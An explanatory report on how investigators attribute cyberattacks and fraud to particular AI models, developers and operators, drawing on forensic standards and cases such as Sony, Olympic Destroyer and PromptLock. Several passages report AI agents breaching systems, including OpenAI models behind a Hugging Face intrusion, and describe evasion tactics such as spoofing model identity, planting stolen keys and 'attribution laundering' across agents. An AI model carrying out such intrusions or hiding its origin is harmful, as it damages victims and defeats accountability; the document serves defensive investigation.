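# Attributing a harmful incident to a specific AI model: evidence and standards of proof

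## What has to be proved to tie an incident to an AI model

Attribution is a reasoned finding about who or what was responsible for an event. When a cyberattack, fraud or other harm involves artificial intelligence, investigators may want to know which AI model acted, which organisation trained it and who was running it at the time. They can answer one of these questions without making progress on the others.

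In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff ran AI analysis tools over a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstructed the timeline and worked out which credentials the intruder had touched. They could tell that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody can download. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the breach, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

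Hugging Face's lack of knowledge was not unusual. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) drew on more than 200 cases from a public database of AI incidents and noted that outside observers generally cannot tell which model a harmful system uses. As a result, they often cannot tell whether somebody misused a general-purpose model or built one for the harmful use, and the two call for different remedies.

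Two other research problems have similar names. Training-data attribution is the problem of identifying which items in a model's training set shaped a given output. The answer may matter a good deal in a copyright dispute, but it doesn't establish who used the model or for what. Detection of machine-written text is only the problem of determining whether a human or a machine wrote a passage. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats detection and identification of the source model as different tasks, because an investigator who knows that some machine wrote a fraudulent message still doesn't know whose machine it was.

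### The chain of claims

The statement that a certain company's model caused an incident contains at least six claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. An AI system took part in the incident.
2. The model belonged to a particular family, such as GPT, Claude or Llama.
3. It was a particular version in a particular configuration, meaning its instructions, tools and settings.
4. It ran on the systems of a particular provider or deployer.
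5. A particular account directed it, and a particular person was behind the account.
6. Its conduct caused the harm.

In an invented case, staff at a haulage firm receive 600 emails, each tailored to the recipient's job, asking them to log in to a fake payroll page. Eleven do, and a week later a thief diverts the salaries of four of them. On the server behind the page, investigators find a script that requested the emails from a commercial model and includes the model's version name. The provider searches its records and finds 600 matching requests, all under one paying account. Together, the script and the records settle the first four claims and half of the fifth. But the account belongs to a dental surgery, whose owner had mistakenly left its access key in a public code repository. Anyone who found the key could have used it, so the investigators have firmly tied the campaign to a model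 and an account but not to a person.

The sixth claim can fail separately. Suppose one of the four victims had reused a password that was already circulating among criminals. She did fall for the email, but the thief may have got in through the older leak. Hoffmann makes this link part of the definition of AI harm: there has to be a direct connection between what the system did and the harm that followed. It is harder to show when many agents share the work. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for recording what groups of AI agents do, describe a tactic they call attribution laundering, in which an operator spreads a harmful act over interchangeable agents. Take away any one agent and another fills in, so no single agent passes the simple test of whether the harm would have happened without it. (Courts have their own rules on causation, which a later section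 takes up.)

Investigators do not have to prove the claims in order. Police who seize the thief's laptop might first prove who committed the theft and never learn which model wrote the emails.

The chain often breaks because different parties hold the evidence for different links. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees the harmful actions, the source accounts and the network traffic, while the company hosting the model holds logs that connect each request to an account. Neither can match the two sets of evidence alone, since the victim does not know which company to ask and the company cannot easily pick out one session among so many. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigative work, with legal process and records from several organisations, can make the match in a single case. They worry about volume, because each incident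 needs its own investigation and agents can produce incidents faster than people can reconstruct them.

Older fields of attribution separate their claims in much the same way. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which state's system carried out a cyber operation, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and stresses that establishing one of these does not establish another. It cites Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment and came to light in 2010. The technical evidence for a US and Israeli origin is strong, but no public record identifies the unit or commander that authorised its use.

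Forensic scientists use similar levels of proof. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for experts in England and Wales, distinguishes the source of a trace, the activity that left it there, and the offence. An expert may be able to say that a fibre came from a certain coat. The expert would need further information to say whether the wearer struck anyone, and the court decides whether the blow was a criminal assault. According to the guidance, experts who confuse the levels can mislead a court into the wrong verdict. In the phishing case, "this model wrote the emails" is a claim about source. To prove that the dentist committed fraud, a prosecutor would also have to establish the activity and the offence.

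### Model, developer and deployer

The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The deployer is the organisation or person that runs the model, or a product built on it, in the setting where the harm arose. Sometimes one company is both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

A hosted model runs on a provider's servers and receives requests over the internet. Hoffmann gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that OpenAI builds on its model GPT-5 for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. If the chatbot misstates what a policy covers, proof that GPT-5 wrote the sentence does not show whether the fault lay in the model or in the instructions and documents it was given. But every request passes through the provider's servers, and the provider usually logs it under an account, which leaves a record outside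 the deployer's control.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model outside the developer's view. When commercial models refused to process logs full of real attack commands, Hugging Face's investigators ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, so none of the attacker's data went to an outside company. If criminals had run the model this way, its developer would have had no logs to hand over. Some uses of open-weight models are easier to trace. Chocron and colleagues point out that many customers rent these models from hosting services like OpenRouter and Fireworks AI. In those cases, the hosting service may hold the best evidence of who used the model, even though it had no part in training it.

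Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, brings in another party. If a fraud ring fine-tunes an open-weight model to write convincing invoices, the original developer made most of the model but had no part in what the ring did with it. Tests that compare outputs may not distinguish the fine-tuned model from the original. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) found that a classifier for image generators confidently assigned fine-tuned variants to a related model already among its known models.

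Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, creates a similar problem for attributing text. Ko and colleagues built a method that correctly identified the "teacher" of every distilled model they examined. This is useful for catching unauthorised copying, but it also suggests that the style of a text may lead an incident investigator to the company that made the teacher model, when the text came from the distilled one.

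Other products route requests among several models, sending easy ones to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Two emails in the same campaign could then come from two developers' models, and even the deployer may be unable to tell which model wrote which if it kept no record of the routing. Attackers also combine models, so a single incident may involve more than one. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI identified two of its own models, one of which, an internal research model, carried out most of the activity.

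Any of these models may run inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and lets it act as an agent. A harness leaves its own traces. Hugging Face's team thought the attacker's system looked like one built on a harness for security research, although they didn't know at the time which model it used. Because the same harness can often run different models, recognising it narrows the list of possible models but isn't enough to identify the one used.

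### Matches, errors and the weight of evidence

Much of the evidence in later sections compares a trace from an incident with something known about a candidate model. In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, a survey of methods for making such comparisons, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide them into fingerprinting and watermarking. A fingerprint is a regularity that a model's outputs have anyway, while a watermark is a signal that someone deliberately added in advance for a detector to find. Either kind of test can produce a false positive, which attributes a trace to a model that did not produce it, or a false miss, which rules out the true source.

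How often a test errs depends heavily on whether the true source is among the candidates. In closed-set identification, the test has to pick from a fixed list, even if the true source isn't on it. *Face-trace* (2026), a study of programs that generate synthetic faces, describes an open-set classifier that can also return "unknown". It gives each image x a score s(x), which is higher the less the image resembles those from known generators. If s(x) is at or below a threshold τ, the classifier picks a known generator, and if s(x) is above τ, it returns "unknown". Raising τ produces more false positives, in which images from unknown generators are attributed to known ones, while lowering it causes the classifier to reject more genuine matches.

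Real investigations are nearly always open-set, meaning the source may be a model the classifier wasn't trained to recognise, while the highest accuracy figures tend to come from closed-set tests under familiar conditions. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, a classifier trained on images from 17 generators correctly attributed 95.8% of test images when all of them came from those 17. When images from ten unseen generators were added, it scored a decent 0.875 out of 1 on a different measure, which combines recognising known generators with rejecting unknown ones.

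New model versions remain a problem even when the list of candidate families is complete. Ko and colleagues trained their method to sort texts among five model families, and the true family was always one of the five. The method was right 99.7% of the time on familiar kinds of text from familiar versions, but only 74.3% of the time when both the kind of text and the version were new.

An accuracy figure also does not tell an investigator how far a match should change anyone's mind. Forensic scientists use the likelihood ratio for that. It measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspected model was the source than if it was not. Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022), in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, place it in the odds form of Bayes' rule:

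posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the new evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. With Hicks and colleagues' numbers, prior odds of 1 to 10 million and a likelihood ratio of 1 million give posterior odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%, so the claim is still probably false. Reporting a million-to-one match as near-certainty commits the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given the claim with the probability of the claim given the evidence. Hicks and colleagues therefore leave the prior odds to the court and ask the scientist only for the likelihood ratio.

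In one doping case, a scientist mistook a likelihood ratio for the probability that a particular person was the source of a sample. A urine sample did not match an athlete's DNA but shared many features with it, and the profile was about a billion times more probable if it came from her sister than from an unrelated person. The scientist reported a 99.9999999% probability that the sister was the source. The athlete's lawyer replied that the athlete had no sister, although she did have a half-sister.

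The same mistake is easy to make with AI models, because "it was not the source" can mean many things. A turn of phrase may be far more probable from the suspected model than from its commercial rivals, which gives a large ratio, but no more probable than from a fine-tuned copy of the same model running on somebody's own hardware, which gives a ratio of about one. A ratio is therefore incomplete unless the expert states the alternative.

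The ratio also falls when evidence could have been spoofed, meaning planted or imitated so that the wrong source is blamed. The easier a trace is to fake, the more likely investigators are to find it even if the suspected model was not involved. Liu and colleagues list forgery among the attacks that identification methods have to withstand, along with prompts that instruct one model to mimic another. In the phishing case, the thief could have typed any version name into the script. The provider's 600 matching requests deserve more weight because the thief had no control over the provider's records.

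That weight still depends on what happened to the records afterwards. *Chain of Custody*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as a process that tracks evidence by documenting each person who handled it, when, and for what purpose. Without such a history, nobody can rule out that a log changed between the incident and the courtroom. Sardianos and colleagues add that the parties under investigation often produce the record themselves, a difficulty that applies especially to AI. Tamper-evident logging can show that nobody altered existing entries, but it cannot by itself show that the provider or deployer recorded everything.

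## How governments attribute cyberattacks and state their confidence

Investigators traced computer intrusions to the people behind them decades before AI agents could carry one out. In 1986 Cliff Stoll, a system administrator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, noticed somebody copying data from the lab's machines. He worked for months with phone companies and with US and West German officials, and they caught those responsible. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND, begins with Stoll's case and then describes the large industry that now does such work alongside governments.

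### From a machine to a government

Attributing a cyberattack can mean identifying the machine, the person or the party ultimately responsible. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, describes a scenario in which all three differ. Somebody takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The commands come from a computer in Arkansas belonging to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen who works for a Russian crime group, is controlling Karen's computer from another in Greece. The group's boss, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior officer in Russia's security service, the FSB. Over dinner two weeks earlier, Ivan had complained to Sergey about activity at a facility in San Francisco, though neither man mentioned hacking.

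Investigators begin by tracing the machines involved. Logs in San Francisco contain the address of Karen's computer, and a subpoena to her internet provider may produce her name. A search of her computer may then reveal malware that regularly contacts an address in Greece. Tracing can fail if the provider has deleted its records, if many customers share one address, or if the next computer is in a country whose police will not help.

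Investigators also compare the intrusion with earlier ones, because attackers reuse tools and methods. Davis and colleagues list malware samples, passwords, stray text inside programs, the servers that send the malware its instructions, and timestamps, which can reveal an attacker's working hours. In the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, the thieves' code contained the misspellings "fandation" and "alreay". Finding the same misspellings in another attack would have been a good sign that the same people were responsible. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, Zeltser's guide for practitioners, adds the choice of victim and the apparent reason for targeting it.

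Analysts give intrusions that share enough of these features a group name, such as APT28 (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat"). At this stage the name only means that the intrusions look alike. Companies also group intrusions differently. FireEye's APT28 is roughly the same group as Microsoft's Strontium and CrowdStrike's Fancy Bear, but the evidence behind the names only partly overlaps.

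Linking a group to people is much harder. Computer forensics can identify George's machine and login, but someone else may have stolen and used the login. Lin's investigators therefore turn to other sources. Past records connect the Greek address with both Chinese and Romanian hackers, and the hackers who have used the malware are mainly Chinese. US intelligence has also infiltrated a private Chinese forum where George once asked about security at the San Francisco facility.

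In 2013 the security company Mandiant, working without a government's help, tied thefts from at least 141 organisations to a group it called APT1. It identified three people it believed were involved and concluded that the group was probably Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. China's government rejected the finding. The head of a rival firm objected that Mandiant had not properly ruled out other culprits or a false flag, meaning evidence planted to incriminate someone else.

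To link the attackers to a state, investigators consider who had the motive and resources, and they rely more on intercepted communications and human sources. CCDCOE's *Attribution*, a legal reference from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, explains that under international law a state is responsible for the actions of its own organs, but for those of private hackers only in certain circumstances, such as when it controls them. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control" over how an operation starts, proceeds and ends. A looser test, "overall control", applies to organised groups and requires the state to support the group and help organise or plan its operations.

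Once a government has identified an attacker, it must decide whether to name it publicly. Rid and Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that this decision depends on the political stakes as well as the evidence. A government may want to deter the attacker, warn other potential victims or prepare the ground for sanctions, but making an accusation also puts it under pressure to respond. Some governments make their accusations through the courts. Keitner, in *Attribution by Indictment*, counted more than a dozen US indictments since 2014 that implicated China, Iran, Russia or North Korea in hacking, including ten from 2018.

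### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies follow common rules for expressing doubt. They appear in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. When analysts state a likelihood in words, they have to use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
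|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The scale excludes 0% and 100%, but officials sometimes claim certainty in public. In SC Magazine's *Nation-state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency described White House attributions, including that of the Sony Pictures attack, as "100 percent".

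Confidence is a separate judgement about the basis for the estimate: how much source material there is, how good it is, how sound the reasoning is and how well the analyst understands the subject. Suppose two analysts both put the probability that a certain group carried out a break-in at 70%. One has malware from a dozen earlier cases and intercepted messages, while the other has a single tip from an untested informant. One more report could easily move the second analyst's estimate to 30% or 95%, so a minister deciding on sanctions would want to know how confident the analyst is as well as the probability.

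The directive also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Someone who reads "We have moderate confidence that the group was probably responsible" can't tell whether the doubt is about the group's responsibility or the sources.

In practice, likelihood and confidence are hard to keep apart. The same factors go into both, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University (2024) that was written in 2019 and has since been declassified. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that one country will probably invade another, but not with low confidence that it will almost certainly invade, because weak sources cannot support near-certainty. The directive also never defined the confidence levels. Most agencies settled on low, moderate and high and gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also counted the number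 of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Analysts seemed to default to "moderate" for most of their work.

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published a guide in 2018 that defines three levels of confidence for attributing cyberattacks. High confidence means "beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative". Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, and the case for any alternative is only circumstantial. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, a briefing for the US Congress, gives almost the same definitions.

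These definitions borrow from the courts, whose standards a later section covers, and they make confidence depend partly on likelihood again. Under the general directive, an analyst with excellent sources could be highly confident that the odds between two suspects are about even, but that would not count as high confidence under the cyber guide, because the other suspect is an obvious alternative. Anyone who reads "high confidence" in an attribution needs to know which meaning the writer intended.

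### What governments publish

When governments publicly attribute a cyberattack, they seldom state a likelihood or a confidence level. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023), a study for the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, examined 164 official attributions of cyber operations to other states, of which the United States made 109, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan 6. The four governments always described the operation and specified an actor, though sometimes only by the name of a hacking group. They sometimes mentioned evidence, but gave a confidence level or likelihood in only a few cases. Japan once called it "highly likely" that China's government was behind the group APT40. Australia never stated a level, although one of its former cyber ambassadors suggested that it aimed for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

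Governments often said little about their evidence. Germany once cited "reliable findings" without specifying them, and a third of Australia's statements referred to advice from its intelligence agencies. Technical advisories, which help companies defend their networks, contain much more evidence, including addresses, malware details and descriptions of the attackers' methods. Since 2020 the United States has sometimes released one alongside a political statement or indictment. But Rupp and Paulus stress that such details tie an intrusion to a group, and that tying the group to a state takes intelligence and political analysis. Governments therefore publish the most evidence for the link between the intrusion and the group, which outsiders could most easily have checked themselves.

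Davis and colleagues reviewed how investigators reached their findings in 19 well-known incidents from 1986 to 2017. They found no standard method for assessing evidence and no common measure of confidence, so two organisations can both report high confidence without having applied the same test. They chose the cases for their variety, so the review can't show how common any one failing is. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish quickly, and their competitors have reasons to disagree.

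### Whether states should have to show their evidence

International law does not oblige a state to publish the evidence behind an attribution. CCDCOE lists eleven states that have said so, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada and Israel. Their main reason is that publication can expose an informant or a tapped network, and the attacker will then change its methods. Rupp and Paulus add that a state that publishes strong evidence once may be expected to do so again. France and Israel also treat disclosure as a sovereign choice to be made case by case.

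Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, accepts that a government may stay silent about an attack. But if it publicly accuses another state, she thinks international law should require it to release enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the claim. Companies and researchers could then test accusations, and states would see more clearly what other states do online, which they need to know before they can agree on rules. If the accuser releases no evidence, the accused government can call the charge unfounded, as Russia and Iran regularly do.

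The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Germany denies any general duty to publish evidence but agrees that states should substantiate their accusations. In 2021 the United States said that public attributions should, "wherever feasible", include enough evidence for cross-checking, though it denied that the law requires this. The qualifier matters because secret sources are likely to be most important in the cases that outsiders are least able to check.

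A state that wants to respond to a cyberattack must meet a "reasonableness" standard, which means acting as a reasonable state would in similar circumstances. According to CCDCOE, what counts as reasonable depends on how reliable, direct and specific the information is, how much of it there is, and how important the right at stake is. Estonia has said that the law does not require absolute certainty, only what is reasonable.

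A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as disabling another state's servers, that a state may take in response to a breach of international law. A government can keep its evidence for an attribution secret, but if it takes countermeasures against the wrong state, they are unlawful even if the mistake was reasonable. Jeremy Davis's *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution* concludes that states taking countermeasures in effect need proof beyond reasonable doubt.

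In work funded by Microsoft, RAND researchers explored a different answer to the mistrust. Their proposed Global Cyber Attribution Consortium would bring together 20 to 40 experts from security companies, universities and research organisations. It would take cases at the victim's request, publish its evidence with a confidence level and record any dissent, but have no power to punish anyone.

Davis and colleagues proposed a consortium that governments could give information to but not join. They feared that governments would withhold evidence, shape findings to suit their interests and divert attention from their own operations. Without government members, the consortium could not attribute some attacks, because only governments hold the necessary intelligence. The researchers also did not settle how it would be funded. Eichensehr sees merit in such a body but wants it to supplement the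 many existing investigators, not replace them.

### Sony Pictures, 2014

In November 2014 a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace broke into Sony Pictures' network. It leaked employees' personal information, company emails and unreleased films, and deleted data with malware. It also threatened cinemas if Sony went ahead with *The Interview*, a comedy about killing the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un. In December the FBI announced that North Korea's government was responsible.

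The FBI gave three reasons for blaming North Korea. The malware was linked to other malware that the FBI knew North Koreans had developed. The attackers used some of the same infrastructure as earlier activity linked to North Korea. And their tools resembled those from an attack on South Korean banks, which the FBI also blamed on North Korea. All three reasons were comparisons with earlier incidents, so they depended on the earlier attributions being correct. The FBI said it could not share the underlying evidence without endangering its sources. Many people agreed that North Korea had the means and the motive, but some security researchers were unconvinced.

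The FBI may have known much more than it said. According to Lin, the attribution reportedly drew on monitoring tools that the United States had placed in advance on networks an adversary might use. If so, investigators had good reason to be confident in the attribution and to keep their evidence secret.

A coalition of security companies led by Novetta then independently checked part of the claim. *Operation Blockbuster*, published in February 2016, tied the Sony attack to the Lazarus Group, the name given to a set of intrusions with shared code and methods. The coalition published its evidence but did not blame a state.

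In September 2018 the US Justice Department unsealed a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The FBI had used about 100 search warrants to examine roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. Agents linked accounts the attackers had used against Sony to accounts Park had used while working for a North Korean front company in China. A 2021 indictment charged two more men and described all three as members of North Korean military intelligence. Prosecutors need only probable cause to bring charges, far less than they would need to convict at trial. But unlike the 2014 statement, the complaint publicly documented the links from the attack to particular accounts and a particular person. Most of this evidence came from the records of email and social media companies, which the attackers could not alter.

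### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

False flags can be crude. In April 2015, hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and covered its social media pages with Islamic State slogans. Many people immediately blamed Islamic State, but by June the security company FireEye had used the attack's infrastructure, malware and timestamps to trace it to APT28, a group linked to the Russian government. Servers and tools are harder to fake than slogans because attackers have to use the ones they have.

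A more skilful forgery appeared on 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer knocked out the Games' website and wireless networks. Security companies soon found similarities to North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. The closest match seemed to be Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden block of data, called a Rich header, to the Windows programs they build, recording which versions of the tools were used. One Olympic Destroyer file had a Rich header identical to that of a Lazarus file.

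Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found that the header did not match the program it was supposed to describe. The header recorded a set of tools from the 1990s, but the code contained features that only a much later version of those tools could have produced. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus file, presumably expecting an analyst to find it.

A contradiction inside the file exposed the forgery and removed the best technical reason for blaming North Korea, but it did not identify the forger. In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over Olympic Destroyer and several other attacks, and alleged that they had deliberately imitated Lazarus. The accusation against Russia rested on a wider investigation of the unit and its officers.

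SC Magazine reported that Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's chief executive, told a summit at Vanderbilt University that states may be reluctant to use false flags because they do not want others to start. There are plenty of exceptions. Davis and colleagues describe a Russian-speaking group that planted Arabic text and Hindi characters in its malware and sent out a document written on a Spanish speaker's computer. They also warn that if investigators came to treat one kind of trace as the equivalent of DNA, capable attackers would concentrate on faking it.

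### What carries over to AI models

That warning also applies to AI. If investigators relied on a particular phrase or coding habit to recognise a model, an attacker could ask a different model to imitate it. Investigators can guard against this as they did with the Pyeongchang attack, by checking each trace against others that should agree with it. They can also state how likely a conclusion is separately from how good the evidence is. An analyst might think it very likely that a certain model wrote a script but have low confidence in that judgement because the only evidence is a comment in the code.

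Tools and habits help identify a group when few other people share them, so the marks of a popular AI model are less useful for this purpose. If a data-wiping program turns up in half of one group's attacks and in one in a thousand attacks by everybody else, finding it gives a likelihood ratio of 500 in favour of the group. If 80% of the group's scripts and 40% of everybody else's bear the marks of a popular AI model, finding those marks gives a ratio of only 2. The marks may be strong evidence about which model wrote a script, but they reveal very little about who asked for it, because millions of people use the popular models.

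AI may even weaken the older kind of evidence. The misspellings in the Bangladesh code were useful because a particular person had made them. If several groups have the same model write their malware, its programs may be free of such slips and resemble one another for reasons that have nothing to do with who sent them. Investigators would then have to rely more on the things attackers still choose or obtain for themselves, such as victims, servers, accounts and payment methods. (The next section grades the traces that AI-assisted attacks leave behind.)

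The Sony case suggests that account records may provide better evidence. The FBI used them to link a group of intrusions to a person, and the provider of a hosted AI model may hold similar records. But an AI developer may be sued over what its model did, whereas an email company has little reason to fear blame for a hacker's messages. RAND's researchers excluded governments from their proposed consortium because governments might steer it away from their own operations. Developers would have a similar motive in an AI investigation, but an independent body would find it hard to investigate without them because they often hold the only logs.

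## Traces found outside the developer's systems

Until a developer opens its logs, investigators have to rely on traces the incident left in places the developer doesn't control, such as the victim's machines, the attacker's servers and public websites. These traces can be enough. In September 2026, four researchers attributed thousands of messages on an old German wiki to OpenAI's agents without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI then confirmed that they were right. But a year earlier, a security company had found the name of an AI model inside new ransomware that turned out to be a university experiment.

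### Keys, model names and prompts

Malware that relies on a hosted model normally contains an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. An investigator who finds the key can ask the provider who holds that account. The key therefore helps to identify the provider and the account, but not the person who used it.

Criminals often use other people's credentials to access AI models. Google has found hackers stealing these credentials and taking over the cloud environments of organisations they have broken into, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who entered a victim's cloud with an exposed access token, switched on the victim's AI services and requested more graphics hardware to run them. Any request the intruder then sent to a model would lead back to the victim's account.

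An attacker could also plant a stolen key to incriminate its owner. The provider can check for this by searching for requests made with that key at the time of the attack that match what the malware would have sent. If the key was only a decoy, the provider will probably find none.

A model's name in a program's code or settings is weaker evidence. It shows which model the programmer meant to use, or wanted an analyst to suspect. Suppose a script names a Claude model but sends its requests to a server the attacker rents. Either that server forwarded the requests to a company that hosts Claude, or another model answered under Claude's name, and the script alone doesn't show which.

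Investigators sometimes also recover the attacker's prompts. CyberInsider's report on Google's review of AI threats in the third quarter of 2026 describes an intruder who combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of prepared agent instructions. Prompts are good evidence that AI was involved and of what the attacker wanted it to do. They are much weaker evidence of which model was used, because the same prompt will run on many models and attackers can copy prompts from one another.

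A transcript of an agent's session records the commands the agent issued and the results that came back, so investigators can compare each step with the victim's logs. If the transcript shows the agent opening a payroll database at 14:02 and the database recorded a login at the same time, the transcript probably came from somebody involved in the attack. But the attacker could have edited it before leaving it behind, for example to change the model's name or remove a person's instructions.

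### Addresses and self-descriptions

A victim's server records the network address of each machine that connects to it. When an agent uses a hosted model, that machine is normally the one running the harness, while the model runs elsewhere and exchanges text with the harness. The address may lead to the deployer, or to a cloud company the deployer rents computers from, without revealing anything about the model. Attackers can also relay their traffic through other people's machines, as they did long before AI.

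Outgoing connections may be more informative than incoming ones. If malware on an office computer calls a hosted model, the office firewall may record a connection to the provider. The attacker cannot easily alter that record without breaking into the firewall. But if staff use the same AI service, investigators also need to show which program opened the connection.

Agents sometimes name the model or company behind them in their messages, code comments or usernames. These names are easy to fake, since an operator can instruct any model to call itself ChatGPT. A model may also do so unprompted because its training data included ChatGPT's outputs. A person can also pose as an agent. In early 2026 the news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent on Moltbook, a social network that was supposed to admit only AI agents.

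### Code style and speed

Security companies often infer from the look of a program that AI wrote it. In April 2024 the company Proofpoint concluded that a criminal group, TA547, had probably used a language model to write a script, because each part had a grammatical and unusually specific comment above it. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026), which tracks attackers, reported a more serious case involving a zero-day exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* calls it the first such exploit that "we believe was developed with AI".

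The word "believe" is appropriate, because a program's style supports only an inference. A careful programmer may comment code in the same way, and an attacker may have copied AI-written code from a public website. Even a correct inference shows only that AI helped to write the program. It does not show that AI chose the target or ran the attack. (The next section takes up statistical methods for identifying the particular model from its style.)

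A quick and sensible response to something unexpected is a better sign of an AI agent than high speed alone. High speed shows that software was doing the work, but ordinary software has been able to send thousands of requests a second for decades. If a login fails and the intruder reads the error message, finds the missing setting and succeeds eleven seconds later, neither a person nor a fixed script is likely to have done it. A few hundred such recoveries in one night would be strong evidence of an agent, though many models could have produced them.

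Speed can also mislead investigators about how many people were involved. CyberInsider reports that a single criminal used a system of several AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. Investigators who estimated the number of people from the amount of work would have looked for a team.

Genuine traces of AI use do not prove that AI caused the harm. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in a public incident monitor, describes an attacker who had the DeepSeek model run attacks autonomously. Those attacks failed because the targets required a login. The attacker then broke in by conventional methods, stole data and ran commands on the victims' systems. An investigator who found the DeepSeek records first could easily have blamed the model for thefts the attacker carried out manually.

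### PromptLock, 2025

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program contained prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In response, the model wrote scripts that searched a computer for valuable files, copied them and encrypted them. ESET had found the program on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus products to check.

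ESET knew of no victims and said the program looked like a proof of concept or was unfinished. Many news reports still presented it as a new criminal weapon. About a week later, researchers at New York University recognised the program as their own. They had built it for a study, *Ransomware 3.0*, to find out whether a language model could carry out a ransomware attack from start to finish. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it.

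ESET correctly identified the model and how the program used it, but was wrong about who made the program and why. The file could not settle those questions, because the researchers had deliberately made their prototype work like real ransomware. ESET should have given more weight to evidence from outside the file, since nobody had reported an infection or paid a ransom. The ransom prompt also contained a Bitcoin address that appeared to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified inventor, and a criminal would have little reason to send the money there.

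The choice of model also made the error harder to correct. The program was designed to use a copy of gpt-oss-20b running outside OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI had no account records that could have led to the university. The error was corrected only because the researchers came forward.

### What the public record confirms

The largest public list of such cases shows how seldom the evidence reaches a particular model. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is an online ledger of published reports of cyberattacks in which somebody has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. On 17 November 2026 it contained 289 incidents since January 2023, including 177 from 2026. Its compilers give each one of three grades:

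| Grade | Evidence required | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The provider, victim, a government or the primary investigator states that AI was used and has evidence such as provider records, recovered prompts, a recording or malware that calls a model | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from artifacts such as AI-written code or comments | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim | 33 |

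"Confirmed" means that somebody in a position to know has confirmed that AI was used, which is only the first claim in the chain. The ledger names a model in 119 of the 289 incidents. Even if all 119 were confirmed cases, at least 27 other confirmed cases would have no named model. One confirmed case is the fraud against the engineering firm Arup, which came to light in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. Investigators can be sure that such a video is synthetic without knowing which program made it.

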